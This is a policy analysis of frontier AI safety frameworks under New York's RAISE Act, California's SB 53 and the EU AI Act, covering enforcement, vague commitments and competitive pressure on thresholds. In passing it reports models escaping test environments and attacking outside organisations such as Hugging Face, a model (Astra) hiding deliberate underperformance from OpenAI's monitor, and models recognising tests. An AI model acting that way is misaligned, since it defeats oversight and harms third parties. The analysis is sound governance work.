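New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, now closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026. That version, codified in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

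The ten subjects are the same, but New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The amending bill from the New York State Senate also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and the department can make rules.

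Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the main duty comes from the law itself. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* explains. Signing the code of practice doesn't exempt a company from the law, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories.

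Signatories of the code promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, which according to the code "goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). In principle, then, a company can't reduce its duties in Europe by writing a weak framework. But "state-of-the-art" is vague, and companies and officials can disagree about what it requires in a given year.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
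|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Is breaking the company's own framework a violation in itself? | Yes | Yes | The Act sets the duty, and the framework helps to show compliance |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
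| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with annual sales of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be €600 million, while a $1 million fine in California would be about one twenty-thousandth of its sales. In the deterrence model described earlier, a penalty that small would not persuade a company to buy an expensive safeguard, so most of the pressure in California has to come from bad publicity, staff and other laws.

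The Commission is also better able to find out what happened, because it can demand documents and evaluate models. The Next Web quoted a Sidley Austin lawyer as saying that refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers is "finable on its own".

### The incentive to promise less

If the law enforces whatever a developer writes, a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. Suppose two companies each release ten models and have outside experts test nine. The first promised outside testing for every model, and the second promised to seek outside advice "where appropriate". The first has clearly broken its framework, and the second probably hasn't. A lawyer would therefore advise the first company to adopt vaguer wording like the second's.

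OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dealing with its most serious alerts is an example of a precise promise. After the alert in September, a training run took hours to stop. If that alert had been serious enough for the limit to apply, and the limit had been in OpenAI's legal framework, the state could have proved a breach with two timestamps. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published for California, says that response teams will investigate and, "if necessary, take action". A breach of that promise would be much harder to prove.

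Other parts of the document are similarly flexible. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" advice from outside experts and will apply "appropriate" safeguards. Two of the document's firmest time limits, for assessing the framework every 12 months and publishing material changes within 30 days, largely repeat what SB 53 already requires. This looks like legal caution, but it isn't good evidence that SB 53 caused it, because OpenAI was already using phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" in April 2025, five months before California enacted the law.

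The law sets minimum content for a framework, which limits how little a company can promise. A framework that left out thresholds entirely would not comply, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty for publishing it. But a company might satisfy the wording by writing that it sets thresholds case by case using expert judgement. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague agreement with them. New York's requirement to write "in detail" should be more effective, particularly if the state issues rules about how much detail it expects.

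Public scrutiny also gives developers a reason to avoid vague wording, because critics can object to a vague clause even if they could never prove that the developer breached it. Scrutiny helps most with clauses that critics already understand and care about, and less with technical passages that few people read.

The strongest reason for a company not to fear making precise commitments is probably that it can amend them. If a developer promises a 30-minute response and finds that it needs an hour, it can change the number and explain why. It risks liability only for breaches before the change. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project summarised the law's requirements to Nolan as adopting a plan and "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

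A vague framework also does not protect a developer from other laws. In August 2026, the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. They warned, without relying on OpenAI's framework, that the company may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could run them safely.

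With fines this low, companies probably have only a modest legal incentive to be vague. Higher fines would give them a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them. New York addresses both effects by fining repeat violations more heavily and requiring detail. California could do something similar when it decides how to apply its law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces early in implementation.

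### The complaint about missing risk tiers

The Midas Project tested the duty to follow a framework in September 2026, when it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported the complaint in the Fortune article *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The complaint concerned the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The framework uses risk tiers from one to three to describe how dangerous a model's abilities are.

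OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, none of the three system cards mentioned the tiers. The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control, because OpenAI's other framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, has no assessment for it. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment only two months earlier.

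Johnston told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," but said a company then has to follow through. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it published its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It also repeated that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* is less definite than the complaint suggests. In it, OpenAI promises to estimate risks using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and defines tiers for only three of the four categories. The fourth is harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI can hardly have broken the law by failing to assign a tier in that category, since the framework defines none.

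For two other categories, a reader can work out the likely answer from the system card, because OpenAI took most of the definitions from the *Preparedness Framework*.

| Category | Does the framework define tiers? | Nearest *Preparedness Framework* finding for Astra | Tier a reader might infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Yes | Critical | 3 |
| CBRN | Yes | High in biology, as a precaution | 2 |
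| Harmful manipulation | No | None | None |
| Loss of control | Yes, but mostly exploratory | Below High in AI self-improvement, which covers only part of the category | Unclear |

The complaint is strongest on loss of control. A model is in Tier 2 if it performs complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection by several methods, including monitoring of its reasoning. Astra was able to hide deliberate underperformance from OpenAI's monitor, which suggests that it might meet part of this definition, but one kind of test does not show that it could evade several methods. A reader also cannot tell whether OpenAI considered Tier 3, which covers a model that outperforms the best human experts and for which monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion. Only OpenAI had the evidence to decide, and it did not give its decision in the system card.

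OpenAI's qualification about what is practicable may not excuse the omission. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. It also says it reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It is hard to see how OpenAI could do this without considering which tier the model belonged in.

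If OpenAI made that assessment for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and its result by release. If OpenAI did not make the assessment, it has to explain why one was not appropriate or practicable for the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

OpenAI could answer that it did assess loss of control and published the results without the label. The Astra system card described tests for sandbagging and unauthorised behaviour, and SB 53 requires summaries of results, not tier numbers. This would be a better defence than pointing to the *Preparedness Framework*, though a court would still have to decide whether the test results amount to the assessment OpenAI had promised.

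The missing tiers also matter less in practice than it first appears. The framework does not list different safeguards for each tier, though Forlini describes it as committing OpenAI to them. In it, OpenAI promises appropriate safeguards and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Assigning Astra to Tier 3 for loss of control would therefore not have automatically required anything, but it would have given outsiders a clear finding to challenge, which is much of the purpose of a transparency law.

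### Which document binds OpenAI

OpenAI's reply raises the question of which of its two frameworks it has to follow. OpenAI states in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under the California law. On the simplest reading, only this framework binds OpenAI, so an assessment under the *Preparedness Framework* wouldn't count unless it also met the *Frontier Governance Framework*'s requirements.

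This reading helps the Midas Project with its September complaint but would weaken other complaints. The *Preparedness Framework* contains the duty to halt development of a Critical model and the disputed clause about misalignment safeguards. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses almost the same definition of Critical cyber ability for its Tier 3 but contains no express duty to halt. It says only that OpenAI may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. If this second framework is the only binding document, OpenAI's arguments about what "halt" meant in August 2026 concerned a voluntary promise, and California could not have fined the company for breaking that promise alone.

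One can reasonably argue that both documents are legally binding. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks, and the *Preparedness Framework* fits that description. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details on how it governs releases. A court might also think that letting a company avoid a duty by moving it into a second document would defeat the law's purpose.

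OpenAI reasonably answers that the *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If every voluntary policy became enforceable, companies would have a reason to publish nothing beyond the legal minimum. SB 53 also refers to a company's framework in the singular, and OpenAI has identified which of its documents is that framework. So the simplest reading, that the law covers only that document, is probably the better one, although it lets a company choose which of its promises the state can enforce.

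The *Preparedness Framework* would still have some legal effect. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. If OpenAI advertised a duty to halt that it never intended to follow, the Attorney General could rely on that rule. The case would be harder to win, because OpenAI could use the good-faith exception and the state would have to show more than a broken promise.

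Anthropic similarly has a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Outsiders who want to know whether a company has broken the law therefore have to read the document it wrote for regulators, which may not be the one its executives cite or newspapers report on.

### Whether a research exemption covers internal tests

In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. Each company had disclosed over the summer that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. The Commission received their answers to its questions on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

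The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. But the AI Act has exemptions for research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported in October that some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official partly disagreed, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the rules would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

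The people who spoke to Bloomberg argued instead that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. On that view, the company could have breached the rules before the escape, and the escape would be evidence of the breach. Article 55 offers some support, because the risks it covers include those from developing a model. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has also said that the rules cover a model's life cycle, according to Arab48. That is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that the rules don't apply during testing.

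If a developer runs a dangerous model in a badly secured environment and by luck nothing escapes, the official's view is that the Act has not yet applied, but on the other view the developer may already have broken it. The official's view makes liability depend partly on luck, while the other could leave little of the research exemption for companies that build the most capable models.

One compromise would exempt models that a company never places on the market and apply the duty to the others during development. In OpenAI's case, this might oddly exempt the more dangerous model, because the company blamed the attack mainly on a research model it never intended to release. The Iowa letter also names GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the two models in the test. The exemption would be harder to apply to that model because it belongs to a family that OpenAI launched that summer.

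California's SB 53 also has gaps. It requires a framework to cover risks from internal use, but its definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A company that never releases a model doesn't have to publish a report on it. Most kinds of reportable "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face attack might qualify only if a model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

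In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quoted its proposal to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. Such a duty would apply however a company defined deployment in its own framework.

### Where an official reading could come from

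As of early December 2026, no court ruling, settlement or formal guidance appears to have established what any disputed clause in a developer's framework requires. California's Attorney General has filed a complaint over the Hugging Face attack, seeking an injunction and civil penalties, but the case does not appear to have produced a ruling.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services and its Attorney General must report each year on incidents and whistleblower complaints. The reports will contain only anonymised, combined information, so readers are unlikely to learn how the state interpreted a particular company's promise. New York's Department of Financial Services could help more by issuing rules on what "in detail" means, which would affect frameworks before a dispute arose.

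A formal EU decision could settle whether the AI Act covers internal tests, but it might not settle what OpenAI or Anthropic promised, because the Commission can find a breach of the Act without choosing between two readings of a company's framework. Under SB 53, a judge ruling on an alleged breach of a framework would have to choose between the readings if the outcome depended on it.

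## How rivals' conduct and readings affect a threshold

Some release thresholds change when a competitor acts. OpenAI reserves the right, in section 4.3 of its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, to lower the safeguards it requires if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The section deals with marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm.

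### The conditions in OpenAI's clause

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has acted this way. It can test a model that is on sale, but the clause also covers models that a rival has developed but not released, which OpenAI usually can't examine. OpenAI would also be judging the rival's model by its own definition of High, and the rival might disagree with the result.

OpenAI must then conclude that lowering its safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". The word "meaningfully" is vague. OpenAI would also measure the increase from a world in which the rival has already acted, so the worse the rival's conduct, the easier this condition is to meet.

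OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the change. It set itself no deadline, so it could do this weeks before a release or on the same day. Either way, outsiders should at least learn that it has used the clause.

Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and share information to validate that claim. This is the most valuable condition because it sets a floor, and OpenAI says it is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. But safeguards differ in kind, so if one company refuses more requests and another monitors its users more closely, each can call its own approach more protective.

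When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments", using public evidence about rivals' safeguards. A careless rival could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI formally adjusting or announcing anything. OpenAI didn't state that section 4.3 governs every such case, though one could argue that it does.

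### How other frameworks depend on rivals

OpenAI's duties apply in full until a rival misbehaves. Since Anthropic moved its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, its duty to pause has depended on where its rivals stand. Version 3.0 of its policy required a pause only if Anthropic had a clear lead or all its competitors had strong safety measures, so one careless competitor close behind was enough to remove the duty.

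If two equally advanced companies adopted that rule and both had weak safeguards, neither would have to pause, because neither would have a clear lead or face competitors with strong safeguards.

Meta's threshold also depends on rivals if their models count as alternatives under its phrase "uniquely enable". Unlike OpenAI, Meta would not have to announce anything or compare safeguards.

### How three companies can lower a standard step by step

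Suppose companies A, B and C sell equally capable models. Criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get dangerous help, using whichever model is easiest to misuse. At first, every model's safeguards let through 1 attempt in 100, so 10 succeed. Strict safeguards turn away honest customers, so each company would like to loosen them. Each follows a rule that a release may add at most 10 successful attempts a year to what criminals can already achieve.

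| Release | Successful attempts a year | Added since the last release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | | |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| A again | 50 | 10 | 40 |

Every company has followed its rule and can honestly report that its release added little, but after four releases criminals succeed five times as often as they did at the start. If the companies had measured against that starting rate, A's first release would have passed and B's would have failed.

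OpenAI's 2021 baseline prevents this kind of slide in its biology threshold, but it covers only a model's capabilities. When deciding on safeguards, OpenAI considers what rivals are doing now.

A requirement to stay more protective than the rival would also stop the slide, provided the companies could judge each other's safeguards accurately. Once A let through 20 attempts, B and C could loosen their safeguards but would have to stay below 20. But suppose each company overestimates the number its latest rival lets through by 10 and sets its own limit 2 below that estimate. B thinks A lets through 30 and settles on 28. C thinks B lets through 38 and settles on 36, and A then thinks C lets through 46 and settles on 44. Each company believes it is more careful than the one before, yet the standard falls almost as fast as it did under the original rule.

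A developer is quite likely to think its rivals' safeguards are weaker than they are. Jailbreaks make news, while developers keep many details of their safeguards secret to avoid helping attackers, as OpenAI did with Astra's full Safeguards Report. A company that wants to loosen its own standard also has a motive to think other companies' standards are low.

### Whether a lone pause reduces risk

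The usual defence of these clauses is that one company's restraint may achieve nothing. In the example, if A returns to its original standard after B and C have loosened their safeguards, it will lose customers and criminals will just use another model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies a similar argument to countries. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead".

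The argument is strongest for misuse, because a criminal can switch to a rival's model. It is weaker when the danger comes from a company's own research. Suppose each of three companies has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing control of a model. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the total risk falls by about a third. The models that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's, and a pause at OpenAI would have prevented that attack whatever its rivals were doing.

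The defence also depends on how companies and governments judge their rivals' strength. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations over the past year had consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people kept describing China as catching up. Qian thinks they often mistake China's ambitions for achievements. If no lead ever feels large enough, companies and governments that rely on this defence can never justify a pause.

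It also assumes that rivals won't follow a good example. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this happens, but points out that Anthropic's racing also encourages others to race. Predicting whether a lone pause reduces risk would require knowing which effect is larger, and neither of them measures that.

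### How rivals read a release or a delay

Rivals see a company's products and announcements but rarely the evidence behind them. When OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, a competitor could conclude that OpenAI had built good safeguards quickly, or that the Critical threshold was looser than it sounded. A competitor that drew the second conclusion would feel freer to loosen its own threshold.

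Delays are harder still to interpret. When Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, Amodei said that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A rival could take this as evidence of real concern about safety, or could conclude from the number of vulnerabilities that Anthropic wasn't ready to start the training run.

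It could instead suspect that the announcement was marketing. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic listed its shares in an offering that raised $81.3 billion. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Anthropic said in its filing for the offering that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Such suspicion is common. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun credited Senator Bernie Sanders with helping to persuade the public that AI risk wasn't a marketing tactic.

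Rivals act on these interpretations. A company that sees a safety problem may check its own models for it, but one that sees weakness has a reason to speed up.

How much a company loses by delaying a release is some guide to its motive. A company whose model is late anyway loses nothing by calling the delay a precaution, so a delay is better evidence of concern when the company could have gone ahead. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported OpenAI as saying that pausing its most capable models in September had hurt it competitively, and that it made such choices without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. But rivals can't see a company's motive or its losses, so they have to decide whether to believe what it says about both.

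### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Companies might restrain themselves without trusting each other if they all knew exactly where catastrophe began. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea with games modeled on climate negotiations.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes an experiment in which 400 students played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. But if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Each player also had €20 that they couldn't spend on chips. If everyone bought 15 chips, each went home with €32.50, and if nobody bought any, each went home with €16.

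Before buying anything, players proposed a group target and made a personal pledge, neither binding. When they knew the danger point was 150, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. All ten groups avoided it when the danger point was certain but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. When the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200, none of 20 groups avoided the loss, whether or not they knew its size. Players facing an uncertain danger point proposed higher targets, averaging about 167 chips, but then bought fewer than 80.

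In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the range and again tested each version with ten groups of ten people.

| Possible danger points | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
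| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

(The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same games. In the 145 to 155 version, the other six groups each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss.)

The collapse follows from how much one chip is worth to its buyer. If the danger point is exactly 150 and the other nine players have bought 15 each, the last player would save about €5 by buying nothing but then lose €15, so buying is in that player's own interest as well as the group's. Economists call this a coordination game because each player wants to do their part as long as the others do theirs.

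If the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one chip reduces the chance of the loss by only 1 in 100. A chip that costs €1 is therefore worth only €0.20 to its buyer: €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 that every chip pays. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, but each player does better by free riding, which means leaving the expensive chips to others.

With a range of *R* chips, one chip reduces a player's expected loss by 15/*R* euros and costs €0.95 net. Buying makes sense only if 15/*R* is at least 0.95, so *R* can be no more than about 15.8. The range of 10 in the 145 to 155 version is within that limit. Groups stopped succeeding in the 140 to 160 version, where the range of 20 exceeds it.

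Unlike these students, AI companies are unequal, they make decisions repeatedly, and much of the harm they risk would fall on other people. The experiments are still a reason to doubt that fear of catastrophe alone will restrain rivals, because nobody can place the danger point for AI within a narrow range.

Uncertainty about a danger point is also different from ambiguous wording. The players all understood the rules the same way but didn't know where the danger point was. Economists, however, use "ambiguity" to mean not knowing the odds. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, cooperation suffered most under that kind of ambiguity, which AI companies also face.

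Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the danger point is very uncertain, cooperation needs deliberate enforcement. Their example is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A country lost more from exclusion than it could gain by free riding.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Companies could agree on a line to stop at, even though agreement can't tell them where the danger begins. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would be based on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The limits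 could change as safeguards improved.

As a yardstick, OpenAI suggested perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had made the case in *Perplexity and Intelligence* eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, then

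perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the formula gives a perplexity of 4, the fourth root of 256. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

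OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, on code it has kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

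Pachocki wants developers to commit to stopping at a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026). He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply.

Companies may not have long to choose a threshold. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. A fall of 0.06 would take almost three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one.

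With an agreed limit, companies would know for certain where to stop, as Barrett and Dannenberg's successful groups did, but they would face no automatic penalty for crossing it. Those players stood to lose €15 if they fell short, whereas a company that crossed the limit might suffer nothing and gain a lead. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits, according to InfoCom. President Trump called the companies' existing agreement, the White House Accord of September 2026, "morally binding", as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reported.

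### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) shared Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But he argued that loss was a poor basis for a limit because it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of a recent model's ability comes from the reinforcement learning that follows.

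He made the point with OpenAI's figures, comparing each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the numbers.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

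A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also expects companies to game a loss limit, a danger with any precise test. For example, a company near the limit could train on less material that resembles the test set, which would worsen its score without making the model much less useful elsewhere.

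His other objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models and more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's recent tests, larger models had lower scores for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that this is hard to interpret because the models are also getting better at recognising tests.

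Some of this criticism applies to a simpler proposal than OpenAI's. Pachocki wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and he had already acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity. Kaplan would combine a capability index with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Companies could game these too, for instance by training for the benchmarks in the index. Each company has also proposed a measure it already uses internally, which a suspicious rival will notice.

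### A number or a judgement

In the three-company example, the standard kept falling because the companies misjudged each other's safeguards. A shared number could prevent similar mistakes about capability, even if it measured danger imperfectly, because everyone would see the same figure. Microsoft has shown that a shared number can work. According to Mowshowitz, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. But Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the test set, and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way, while most rivals divide it differently. Outsiders also can't check the scores OpenAI reports for its own models.

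Shared numbers also become outdated. California uses a figure of 10^26 training operations to decide which developers SB 53 covers, and it was meant to single out the most advanced ones. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train.

Expert judgement can take account of reinforcement learning, safeguards and anything else that matters. But a rival that dislikes the result can say the experts were too lenient and use that to justify relaxing its own standard. If companies game a numerical threshold, they could all stay within it and be satisfied with one another while their models become more dangerous. That may be worse than a disputed judgement, because companies in a dispute know they disagree.

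Kaplan's summary suggests a way to combine a limit on loss with a judgement about the finished model. He writes that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with a very low loss is therefore probably quite capable, so reaching the limit is a good reason to stop. But the comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5 suggests that a model that hasn't reached the limit may still be dangerous. So its developer should also need a favourable judgement about the finished model before going ahead. Rivals could still dispute that judgement, but no company could use it to justify crossing the agreed limit.

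## How clearer drafting and outside review can narrow disagreement

A developer can settle some disagreements about a threshold by wording it more clearly, and it can let outsiders check how it applies the threshold. Neither step will show where real danger begins, so even a perfectly clear threshold can be in the wrong place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) separates problems caused by a lack of scientific consensus from cases where people agree on what to do but fail to do it. Clearer drafting makes those failures easier to see.

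### Redrafting one threshold

OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" for novices without specifying how to measure it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the twelve companies it assessed used similarly vague terms, such as "meaningful uplift", and that eight scored 10 per cent or less for quantifying their thresholds.

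The table redrafts OpenAI's threshold in six steps. No company uses this wording, and the numbers are only illustrations.

| Step | Wording added |
|---|---|
| Define the terms | Help is "meaningful" if it raises the share of novices who complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks by at least 10 percentage points, compared with the tools of 2021. A novice has a science degree but no specialist training. |
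| Add borderline cases | A model that makes novices faster, but doesn't help more of them finish, is not High. A model that helps no more than a rival's existing product can still be High. |
| State which result counts | The company treats a model as High unless the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase is below 10 points. |
| Publish interpretations early | The company publishes any new interpretation at least 60 days before it relies on it for a release. |
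| Log every change | Each revision lists the words removed and added, the reason, and the models affected. |
| Name who decides | A board committee rules on disputed wording and publishes its reasons. The stricter reading applies until it rules. |

The definition specifies what to measure, so people who care about the average novice and people who count successful attacks can argue about the same figure. But a model that helps one more novice in a hundred succeed now falls below the threshold, even though one success could be catastrophic. Critics will also attack the 10-point threshold in a way they couldn't attack the word "meaningful".

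Published borderline cases show that the developer has considered a situation and decided how to treat it. A reader may still think that novices who work faster are more dangerous, but can no longer claim that the text is unclear about them. However, detailed cases about weapons could help people trying to build them, so the developer would have to keep some cases secret. Readers may also assume that the threshold doesn't cover anything unlike the published cases.

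It is important to state which result counts because trials are often inconclusive. Suppose 100 novices attempt the tasks with the model and 100 without it, and 10 of those without it succeed. By the usual approximation, the trial shows that the model is below the threshold only if 11 or fewer succeed with it, and above the threshold only if 31 or more do. Any number from 12 to 30 is inconclusive and counts as High under the redraft. The company would therefore have to add safeguards to some models that probably give novices very little help. With 1,600 people in each group, the inconclusive range would shrink to success rates of about 18 to 22 per cent, but a trial that large would be slow.

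Publishing interpretations early makes the company choose a reading before it knows which one suits its next model. OpenAI, by contrast, explained its disputed clause on misalignment safeguards only in the system card of the model it exempted. The drawback of early publication is a 60-day delay whenever an unforeseen question comes up just before a release. A company could avoid the delay by interpreting the text privately, so early publication works only if someone outside the company can see its internal rulings.

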